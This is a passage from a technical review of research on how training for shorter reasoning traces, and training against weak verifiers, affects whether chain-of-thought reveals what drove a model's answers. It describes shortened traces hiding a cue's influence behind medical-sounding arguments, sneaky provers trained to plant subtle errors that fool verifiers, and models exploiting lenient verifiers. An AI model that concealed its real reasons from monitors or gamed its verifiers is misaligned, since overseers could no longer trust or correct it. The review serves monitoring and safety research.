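A program can count the tokens in a reasoning trace without understanding them, so training can easily reward shorter traces, and several widely used methods do. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the traces of models trained this way still show what determined their answers. They trained three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They then studied the models' traces on very different questions, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether a tax credit is good policy.

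### Three rewards for brevity

All three methods start from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the formulas below, |*y*| is the length of a response *y* in tokens.

ThinkPrune sets a hard limit of *L* tokens. A program cuts off each response at the limit and grades whatever is left:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ cut at } L \text{ is correct}\,]$$

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether it uses 400 tokens or 3,900, so the method encourages the model to shorten only responses that would exceed the limit.

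L1 puts a target length *b* in the prompt, for example "Think for 1000 tokens", and deducts points for missing it:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ is correct}\,] - \alpha\,\bigl|\,b - |y|\,\bigr|$$

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, which applies to both right and wrong answers. A response that is too short loses as much as one that is too long. The researchers ran their L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

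The group length penalty compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If the shortest has *n*<sub>min</sub> tokens and the longest *n*<sub>max</sub>, then

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{|y| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

A right answer earns 1 + βλ, where β is the weight of the length reward. A wrong answer earns βλ if λ is negative and nothing otherwise, so it never gains from being short. If a model gives three right answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their values of λ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If it later gives right answers of 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, the values are the same, so a 1,000-token answer that used to earn the largest bonus now gets the largest penalty. The pressure to be shorter continues as long as the responses differ in length.

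These rewards give different values to *c*, the penalty for writing a step in the earlier sum *a* + *v* − *c*. A hard limit doesn't penalize an extra step until the trace gets close to the limit. L1 slightly rewards an extra step if the trace is below its target and slightly penalizes it if the trace is above. The group penalty almost always penalizes an extra step in a right answer.

### How much a trace tells its reader

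To measure faithfulness, the researchers borrowed a test from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It assumes that a faithful trace should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then guesses how the first model will answer a related question, once without the trace and once with it. If its accuracy is *a*<sub>0</sub> without the trace and *a*<sub>1</sub> with it, the normalised gain is

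$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A gain of 1 means the predictor guesses perfectly with the trace, 0 means the trace doesn't help, and a negative value means the trace makes the guesses worse. The questions come from seven datasets. In six, they describe a person, such as a patient or an employee, and ask for a prediction about them, while in the seventh they ask which group a self-driving car should spare. The related question usually describes another real person in the dataset who differs in one or two respects.

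Suppose the predictor guesses 60 of 100 answers correctly without the traces and 75 with them. The gain is 15 out of a possible 40, or 37.5%. But the possible gain is smaller if the model gives different answers when asked the same question twice. If the best possible guesses would be right 85 times, the highest possible gain is 62.5%, and these traces achieve 60% of it. Now suppose training makes the model more erratic, so that the best possible guesses are right only 75 times and the highest possible gain drops to 37.5%. Traces that still achieve 60% of the highest possible gain now give a gain of 22.5%, even though they may be as informative as before.

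The measure also depends on the task. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37% for 18 models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used different tasks and explanations written after the fact, and found that untrained models' explanations did not help any of five predictors.

The monitorability test adds a cue to the question, such as a sentence saying that most doctors choose option D, and asks whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the cue influenced the answer. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the share of responses that choose D with the cue, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share without it. By the calculation that Bürger and colleagues used for deleted facts, at least a share *R* = (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*q*<sub>1</sub> of the D answers came from the cue. The score, called g-mean², is

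$$\min\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right)\sqrt{s_0 s_1}$$

where *f* is the share of those D answers that the monitor flags. The other two terms reward it for not raising false alarms: *s*<sub>0</sub> is the share of traces it leaves unflagged when there was no cue, and *s*<sub>1</sub> the share when there was a cue but the model chose something else.

Suppose the model chooses D in 60 of 100 responses with the cue and 15 of 100 without it, so *R* is 0.75. The monitor flags 30 of the 60, so *f* is 0.5 and the first term is about 0.67. If it correctly leaves 90% of the traces in each of the other two groups unflagged, the score is 0.67 × 0.9, or 0.60. A monitor that flags every trace or none scores 0.

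### Less predictable answers

The researchers tested each model in five settings: the hard limit, the group penalty, and L1 with three targets. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and setting, the predictors gained significantly less from the trace than they had before training. The table shows the normalised gain in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
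| Hard limit | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Group length penalty | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Shorter traces weren't always worse. On Qwen3-8B, the hard limit cut the average trace by 42% and the group penalty cut it by 65%, and neither reduced faithfulness. Both models solved 91% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 92% for the original. This is good evidence that the original traces contained a lot of text that was unnecessary for a predictor.

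The same group penalty worked much worse on Qwen3-4B. It shortened the traces by 75%, but the gain fell from 32.7% to 23.0%. Accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 89% to 90%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and length would have considered the training a success.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to inconsistent answers. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only 0.46 with the change in length. They also estimated how much of each loss came from a lower ceiling, using the reasoning from the example above. The lower ceiling explained more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. The other three settings all used Qwen3-4B. With targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, the lower ceiling explained only about a quarter of the loss, so most of it must have come from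 traces that conveyed a smaller share of what they could have.

The biggest drop came on a dataset of women of Pima heritage, a Native American group with high rates of diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. A reader of one trace could predict most of the model's other answers, and the gain was 76.7%.

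After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model predicted diabetes in 91% of its responses for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain fell to 11.8%. Yet its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. A doctor reading one would learn which factor the model ranks as most important, but not that another run might give the same patient the opposite answer.

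Training sometimes had the opposite effect. On a bank marketing dataset, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised the gain by around 20 percentage points.

Omitting steps could cause the inconsistency. If the longer traces included a step that settled borderline cases the same way every time, removing it would make the answers vary. The study can't rule this out because the researchers didn't restore missing steps to see whether the answers became stable again.

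The closest test of decision-relevant steps was a separate analysis of pairs where the model gave different answers to the two questions. In these pairs, the fact that differed between the two people may have decided the answer. Even before training, the traces misled the predictors on these pairs, lowering their accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. In one pair, two Pima patients differed only in their genetic risk. The original Olmo3-7B predicted no diabetes for the low-risk patient and diabetes for the medium-risk one. In its trace for the first patient, the model mentioned genetic risk, set it aside and concluded that glucose was what mattered. All three predictors guessed wrong about the second patient when they read this trace and right when they didn't.

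Training for shorter traces lowered accuracy on such pairs by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. This is the study's most direct evidence that the shorter traces lost information about what determines an answer. The effect is modest, and some of the answers may have differed by chance.

### Cues that stayed and cues that disappeared

The researchers tested monitorability with two kinds of cue. The first tested sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they want. A user asks for a view on, say, export controls, and the conversation also contains either a profile of the user's politics or emails and messages from which the model can infer them.

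A monitor could still detect this influence after training. No model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces typically opened with a summary of the user's opinions and connected the answer to them, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". The trained models were no more sycophantic than the originals.

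The second kind of cue was a claim, in a multiple-choice medical question, that most colleagues believed a particular wrong option was correct or that doctors most often chose it. On these questions, the score fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. With the 512-token target, however, it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The loss of monitorability was more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's traces compared with their original length (a correlation of 0.68) than to the number of tokens in them. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under the hard limit, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't assume that a 500-token trace is long enough just because another model's traces of that length were easy to monitor.

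When the models gave the cued answer, the shortened traces hid the influence in two ways:

- The trace no longer mentioned the cue. On Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 6% of these responses before training and 40% with the 512-token target.
- The trace mentioned the cue, but as agreement with a medical argument. This rose from 11% to 37% on Qwen3-4B, with lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect".

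In a question that shows the first kind, a teenager who takes the antidepressant sertraline and the antipsychotic haloperidol develops a high fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The right treatment is dantrolene, but the cue is a statement that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine before and after training. The original model gave the cue as its reason, while the trained model made a medical argument for the drug and didn't mention the cue. A reader of the second trace might check the medical argument but would have no reason to suspect that the model was following the cue.

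The second kind may be harder for a weak monitor to catch, because a search for the word "colleagues" would still find the sentence about them, but that sentence now looks like reassurance. In both cases, an easier reason has replaced the one that mattered, which is the third omission in the colchicine example.

It isn't clear why the medical cues disappeared and the users' opinions didn't. One possible reason is that a model answering a medical question can always write down a respectable argument in place of the cue, while a question about what to tell Greg leaves it fewer arguments to use. None of the training problems contained either kind of cue, so the models were not rewarded for hiding them. They learned to write less about mathematics, and then also wrote less when answering these questions.

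The cue's influence also grew in some cases. Before training, the claim about what doctors most often choose raised Olmo3-7B's chance of giving the cued answer by 25 percentage points. After training with the 512-token target, the claim raised it by 35 points, while the model's traces revealed this influence less.

However, in the worst setting, with the 512-token target, all three models solved only 68 or 69% of the problems on the mathematics test, down from around 90%. Most developers would reject such a model for its mistakes before looking at its traces.

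### A larger model

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied a length penalty to a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the first step of a study on restoring lost monitorability. The model wrote eight responses to each science question, and the researchers cautiously penalized those longer than the median only when all eight were right.

After 200 training steps, the median trace had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. The combined score for coverage and legibility, on the scale that Emmons and colleagues used, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Accuracy fell from 50% to 44% on the science questions and from 78% to 59% on 60 competition mathematics problems. The model had evidently stopped writing some of the reasoning it needed.

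One of the mathematics problems is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin 5*x*) for *x* strictly between 0 and 2π, and add the number of points where the curve only touches the axis. The shortened trace includes a reminder that the endpoints don't count. The model then looked for endpoints among the solutions of sin 5*x* = 1 and sin 5*x* = −1 and found none. But the endpoints are solutions of sin 5*x* = 0, which it never checked, so it counted one zero too many and answered 150 instead of 149. A weak monitor would see that the model had remembered to exclude the endpoints and had carried out a check, but might not notice that it had checked the wrong cases.

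In another example, the question has ten options. The shortened trace includes a statement that many of them are false and that H is true, but it has no discussion of the other nine individually. H is correct, yet a reader who preferred another option would find no argument against it.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the shorter-trace model to write traces that made its own output easier to predict. On the science questions, this regained 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. Traces less than half as long as the originals could hold most of the missing material, so much of the loss seems to have come from what the penalty rewarded.

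### Whether the padding goes first

A length penalty would do little harm if models responded by cutting padding first, since their traces contain plenty of it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the steps they classed as inefficient and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

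In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) looked at which text a penalty removes. They stopped a model after each step of its trace and told it to answer immediately. The first step at which it answered correctly is its commitment point, and they call everything after that performative. The model doesn't need this later text to reach the answer, although a final explanation can still help a reader.

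Their own method, ProFIL, uses a probe trained to recognise performative steps from the original model's activations. They withheld the reward from any response the probe rated as too performative. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a small penalty for every character.

On 131 programming problems, the probe classed 35 traces as performative after ordinary training, 49 after training with the length penalty and 10 after training with ProFIL. The length penalty shortened the average trace by 8%, so the model seems to have cut other text and kept the padding. In an example the researchers chose for its contrast, the model notes in its trace that the result could be negative and keeps repeating the same points, but its program starts the search for the maximum at zero and gets the answer wrong.

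This evidence is suggestive at best, because the uncertainty ranges for 35 and 49 overlap and the researchers trained only one model under each condition. When a separate model compared pairs of traces without knowing their origin, it found the length-penalty traces about as padded as the ordinary ones. It is safer to conclude that the penalty failed to reduce padding than that it increased it. ProFIL's final model also solved fewer problems, 18% compared with 21% after ordinary training.

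### Training without a length reward

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, not with a copy trained on the same mathematics problems without a length reward. Some of the changes could therefore have come from training on the mathematics problems.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* measured how monitorability changed in Qwen3-4B and a smaller model over 800 steps of training that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Monitorability rose most in the first 300 steps, by up to 0.11 when training on mathematics problems and 0.17 when training on instruction-following exercises. Between steps 300 and 800, the models trained on mathematics lost 0.04 from their peak, while those trained on a mixture of subjects gained another 0.09. The paper uses a slightly different version of g-mean², so the scores aren't directly comparable, but these changes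 are as large as most of the losses on the medical questions. They are smaller than the drop of more than 0.2 with the 512-token target.

In the same work, a test of hard limits gave evidence against the concern about omission. The smaller model's average monitorability was 0.29 with a limit of 8,192 tokens during training, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.36 with 4,096. The suggested explanation is that a generous limit lets the model wander, which makes its traces harder to monitor. This fits the results for ThinkPrune, the mildest of the three methods. A limit that affects only the longest traces probably removes more repetition than reasoning.

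Earlier experiments on length penalties also produced conflicting results, according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a penalty reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from penalizing word count, but some of their models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because the program counted words by the spaces between them and Chinese is written without spaces.

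### Small models and well-informed readers

The three models in the main study have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems companies most want to monitor. The researchers also trained them only on mathematics. A length reward on medical questions could do more damage, because it would act directly on the steps a doctor wants to see.

The results don't cover agents, which take many actions in a row and could hide a harmful one among them. The researchers tried a benchmark in which agents pursue a secret task alongside their official one, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't do the tasks reliably enough to measure anything.

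The readers in these tests had several advantages. The predictors had 20 to 32 billion parameters, several times as many as the models whose traces they read. The monitor's instructions included the exact wording of the cue. A monitor that had to notice an unexpected influence in a more capable model's work would probably miss more. The readers also played no part in training, so the models had no opportunity to tailor their traces to them.

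## Training a model against a weak verifier

The monitors in the length experiments read traces only after training had finished. A developer can also use a weaker model during training, by rewarding the stronger model when the weaker one accepts its work. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this method at OpenAI on school mathematics problems. The results give some reason to think that training against a weak verifier can preserve steps in a trace as well as remove them.

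### The prover and the verifier

The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as exchanges in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover writes one solution, made up of a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the verifier scores it without asking questions. Both are language models from the GPT-4 family.

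Two conditions define what the researchers want:

- Completeness: the prover always gives the right answer, and the verifier always accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong answer, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. Neither condition explicitly requires steps, so the prover has to show them only if the verifier needs them to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the verifier can solve the problem by itself, a prover that writes only "the answer is 5" can satisfy both conditions.

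Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, the verifier first learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against that verifier. The prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. In either role it should convince the verifier, with correct solutions if helpful and incorrect ones if sneaky. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round should fail in the next.

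Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward in the helpful role is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the sneaky role, "right" and "wrong" change places. Suppose a helpful prover makes four attempts at a problem:

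| Attempt | Answer | *V′* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | wrong | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | right | −0.4 | −1 |
| D | wrong | −0.6 | −1 |

Attempt C is correct but gets a lower reward than attempt B, which is wrong. If C scored badly because the verifier couldn't follow one of its steps, training pushes the prover to write more like A, perhaps by dropping that step. This can make *v* very large in the earlier sum *a* + *v* − *c*. If a step moves a correct solution from just above the average to just below it, the solution loses about a full point.

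Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it worked better than one that put correctness first. The alternative gave −2 to any answer that didn't fit the prover's role and gave every other answer the verifier's score. Under that reward, the sneaky prover didn't consistently need longer to fool each new verifier. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

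### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

The researchers then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. Part of the difference may come from length, since a reader can't finish a long solution in 45 seconds.

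Training with the verifier avoided this problem. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written derivations. The prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but its accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy the legibility tax. They cite Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, in which he proposes measuring such losses by the extra computation needed to make up for them. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match the original performance, the tax is 100%.

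OpenAI's sample solutions suggest that training against the verifier made traces fuller. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model gave two calculations and the answer. After five rounds of training, the prover stated each person's age and explained where each multiplication came from. However, its prompt asked for a detailed explanation of every step, while the original model's prompt gave two worked examples and asked it to show its work, so the verifier may not account for all of the difference.

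The human test would also have missed many omissions. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so someone who rejected a right answer because of a missing step would presumably have been marked wrong. The researchers also left out problems on which a prover's 128 sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third in each round. They acknowledge that their definition of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned. The study therefore supports the claim that a weak verifier can help people judge answers, but it didn't measure whether the traces contained the steps that determined those answers.

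### Mistakes that are harder to find

The sneaky prover's solutions show what a weak verifier learns to catch. In an early round, the prover set up the right calculation for the problem about Shawna's father, then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age, and concluded that the father was 75. Every calculation in the later solution is correct, so the reader has to go back to the question and check which number belongs to which person to find the mistake.

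Kirchner and colleagues saw this change more widely when they had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose with each round, but the lowest rating stayed low. The flaws had become fewer and more local, and some were errors in translating the question into equations.

People also seemed to find the later mistakes harder to spot, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions with a limit of one minute each. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy.

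The training plausibly explains this trend. Once the verifier could recognise bad arithmetic, the sneaky prover earned a reward only for errors that the verifier still missed. A monitor that has learned to catch obvious mistakes may therefore face a larger share of subtle ones.

### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues kept the prover the same and varied the computing power used for the verifier's pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text.

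| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | What happened in training | Resulting prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | unstable | weak, with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | the verifier became harder to fool | increasingly accurate; people could judge its solutions in the one case tested |
| Equal | the verifier did not become harder to fool | accurate, with poor legibility |

The smallest verifier gave the prover little useful guidance. One solution from this training begins by repeatedly proposing to "define some useful concepts". It then treats the ages of Shawna and her father as sums of money and gives an answer of 385 dollars instead of 45 years. The solution is padded and nonsensical, rather than a tidy trace with a step missing. The researchers suggest that verification may be impossible if the verifier can't check the work at all.

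They explain the failure of the equal-sized verifier differently, saying that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when the two models are very similar. Another possible reason, more directly related to omission, is that a verifier able to solve the problem itself depends less on the prover's steps, so its score rewards the prover less for writing them clearly.

These explanations are uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues say badly chosen training settings could have caused both failures. The human evidence on the equal-sized verifier comes from the flawed pilot, and the researchers reported no human test for the smallest one.

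Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked each verifier with newly trained sneaky provers, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of the attacks fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports a similar trend for another training method, with results generally improving as the verifier got larger. Verifiers from the trained model's own family did worse than the best ones from other families.

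Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, regardless of correctness, much as ordinary training on human approval rewards a model for a rater's score. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, then trained the next verifier using solutions from that round. Later verifiers generally took longer to mislead, but people did not get better at judging the solutions from round to round. This finding also comes from the pilot. It suggests that a verifier becoming harder to fool is not enough to show that people can check the prover's work.

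### What weak verifiers do with a step they can't judge

In the colchicine example, the small verifier lowered the score of a trace containing a claim it couldn't evaluate. Real verifiers may do the opposite. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) doesn't train any models. A stronger model defends its answer to a difficult question with a list of short claims, and a weaker model challenges those claims before accepting or rejecting the answer.

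When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to graduate-level science questions, 84.2% of those that passed without revision were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, only 15.2% of the answers that passed were right, about seven percentage points below the rate for the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

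In training, a verifier like this wouldn't push the prover to drop a hard step. It might even encourage the prover to include hard steps, if it questions easier claims but lets hard ones pass. But it would reward a false claim about colchicine as readily as a true one.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same leniency in a larger test. They asked 29 models to check 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians had marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on a claim without enough justification. The weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Training against such a verifier gives the prover almost no incentive to justify its steps.

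Training against a lenient verifier can make matters worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier that compared each answer with a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then checked for cases where the verifier had wrongly given credit.

The panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits given by the verifiers. About seven in ten of these rewarded an answer with something missing. In 36.0% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, and in another 34.6% the verifier treated something absent or unstated as present. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, made roughly seven times as many mistakes as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of newly earned credits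 that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

This is good evidence that a verifier can miss omissions and that a model trained against it learns to exploit this. However, the content was missing from final answers, not from reasoning traces. These verifiers also stayed fixed, whereas Kirchner and colleagues retrained theirs on the prover's latest misleading outputs.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty verifiers, describes an extreme case in which training against a model judge ended with 94% of outputs reduced to the heading "Thought Process:".

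### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another turn its working into something a reader can check. They also worried that training a model's own trace could encourage it to hide its intentions, which is another reason not to train the solver's trace.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built a small version of such a game. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat as a solver, then froze it. They trained another copy of the base model to translate the solver's traces in two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator saw the true answer and had to argue for a different one. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters as the solver.

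For each problem and role, the researchers sampled four translations and rescaled the verifier's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *v′* is the rescaled score, the faithful translator's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the answer differs from the solver's, or } v' \le 0 \\ v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver was right} \\ -v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \text{ and the solver was wrong} \end{cases}$$

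The last line is meant to discourage convincing translations of wrong answers. But with only four translations, *v′* can't exceed about 1.7, so even a highly convincing translation of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than one that scores below average. The translator gets the smallest penalty on a wrong answer when its translation is barely more convincing than average.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
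|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained as in the original game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappeared. The size of the improvement over the original game is less certain, because Kim and Lee's single prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which they say may have caused much of its low score.

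Kim and Lee also ran no tests with people, so it is unclear whether the translations were more legible. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, but the prompt supplied that answer, so the translator only had to copy it. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness. It does not count as faithfulness in this report, because two traces can share an answer and give different reasons for it.

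In one of the paper's examples, a translator drops a step that matters. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 + 126 to get 168. Before training, the faithful translator included both calculations. After eight rounds, it still gives yesterday's 42 books and works out today's 126, but it states the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

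The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Without the addition, the right and wrong solutions differ only in their last number. The untrained solver had also left out the addition when it answered 126, so that step is where a reader should look for a mistake.

Training against the verifier seems to have removed the addition, even though the reward didn't penalise length and the translator's instructions were to explain every step and make no logical leaps. The verifier may have been able to add 42 and 126 without help, or it may have learned to score short, tidy solutions higher whatever they contained. Kim and Lee describe the later translations as generally shorter and more structured, and present this one as getting straight to the point.

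One example can't show how often translations leave out a step, and most adults would supply this missing addition themselves. The researchers could measure this by counting the translations whose final number doesn't come from any written calculation. A developer who keeps the solver's original trace, which still contains the step, can compare it with the translation, but a reader who sees only the translation can't.

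### When a verifier would punish a missing step

Training a verifier on wrong answers could still help keep important steps in the prover's solutions. If solutions without a certain step are usually wrong, the verifier can learn to give them lower scores, which rewards the prover for writing the step.

Suppose the verifier's training set contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to questions like the one about colchicine. Let *m*<sub>r</sub> be the share of right solutions that lack the interaction check and *m*<sub>w</sub> the share of wrong ones that lack it. The chance that a solution without the check is right is then

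$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{no check}) = \frac{m_r}{m_r + m_w}$$

Suppose half the solutions are right, and the check is missing from 20% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A solution without the check then has a 25% chance of being right, compared with 67% for one that includes it, so the verifier should learn to give lower scores to solutions that omit it. But if the prover learns to do the check silently, so that 60% of the right solutions omit it too, both chances become 50% and the omission no longer helps the verifier predict whether the answer is right. The verifier therefore stops protecting the step once the model can manage without writing it, even though a pharmacist would still want to read it.

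A sneaky prover helps at first, because the verifier learns from its wrong answers what a missing check can lead to. But once the prover starts claiming checks it never did, the verifier can reject a false claim only if it has learned the relevant facts, such as that clarithromycin interacts with colchicine. More training examples may not give a small model enough knowledge of pharmacology to judge every such claim.

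The labels also have to be right. If the person who wrote the answer key overlooked the colchicine, the key will list clarithromycin as the correct answer, and the verifier will be trained to reject solutions that include a proper check. Kirchner and colleagues had a known answer for every problem and expect their method to be less useful where such answers are hard or expensive to get.

Even perfect answer labels may contain no information about the reasons for an answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a setting where a computer can calculate which facts matter. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain each decision by citing the features behind it.

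A verifier that checked only the decision picked the worse of two explanations 50.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss. When the researchers trained the model against this verifier, 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal because the model already stated every decision correctly, and its explanations hardly changed. Training with an exact reward for citing the right features raised the explanations' average score from 0.73 to 0.87.

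More lenient verifiers led the model to pad its reasoning. One rewarded the model for citing enough features to settle the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite almost everything, in one case eight features when only three determined the decision. The verifier's score rose to 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. Rewarding completeness can therefore hide the decisive fact among irrelevant ones instead of removing it, and a weak monitor may miss it in either case.

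A more direct solution is to label the missing steps. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if they had fatal errors or critical gaps. A verifier trained on these scores can mark down a proof for skipping a step even when its conclusion is true. But the verifier could also give the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist, so the researchers trained another model to check the reported faults. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

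This verifier wasn't weak, since the researchers also used it as the starting point for the model that wrote the proofs. The labels it was trained on reflect what expert mathematicians consider a gap, which isn't always clear. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) notes that a minor gap can pass for a concise argument. An expert may accept a proof that skips a line a weaker reader needs, and a verifier trained on that expert's scores would learn to accept it too.

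## Training for traces that weaker models can continue

A verifier judges another model's finished work, and it may accept a solution with a missing step. Another way to test legibility is to cut a trace short, give the first part to a second model and see whether that model can finish the task. If the trace skips a step that the second model can't supply, the second model should go wrong. Training on this test would therefore discourage skipping such a step, whereas a length penalty rewards it.

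### Measuring how well traces transfer

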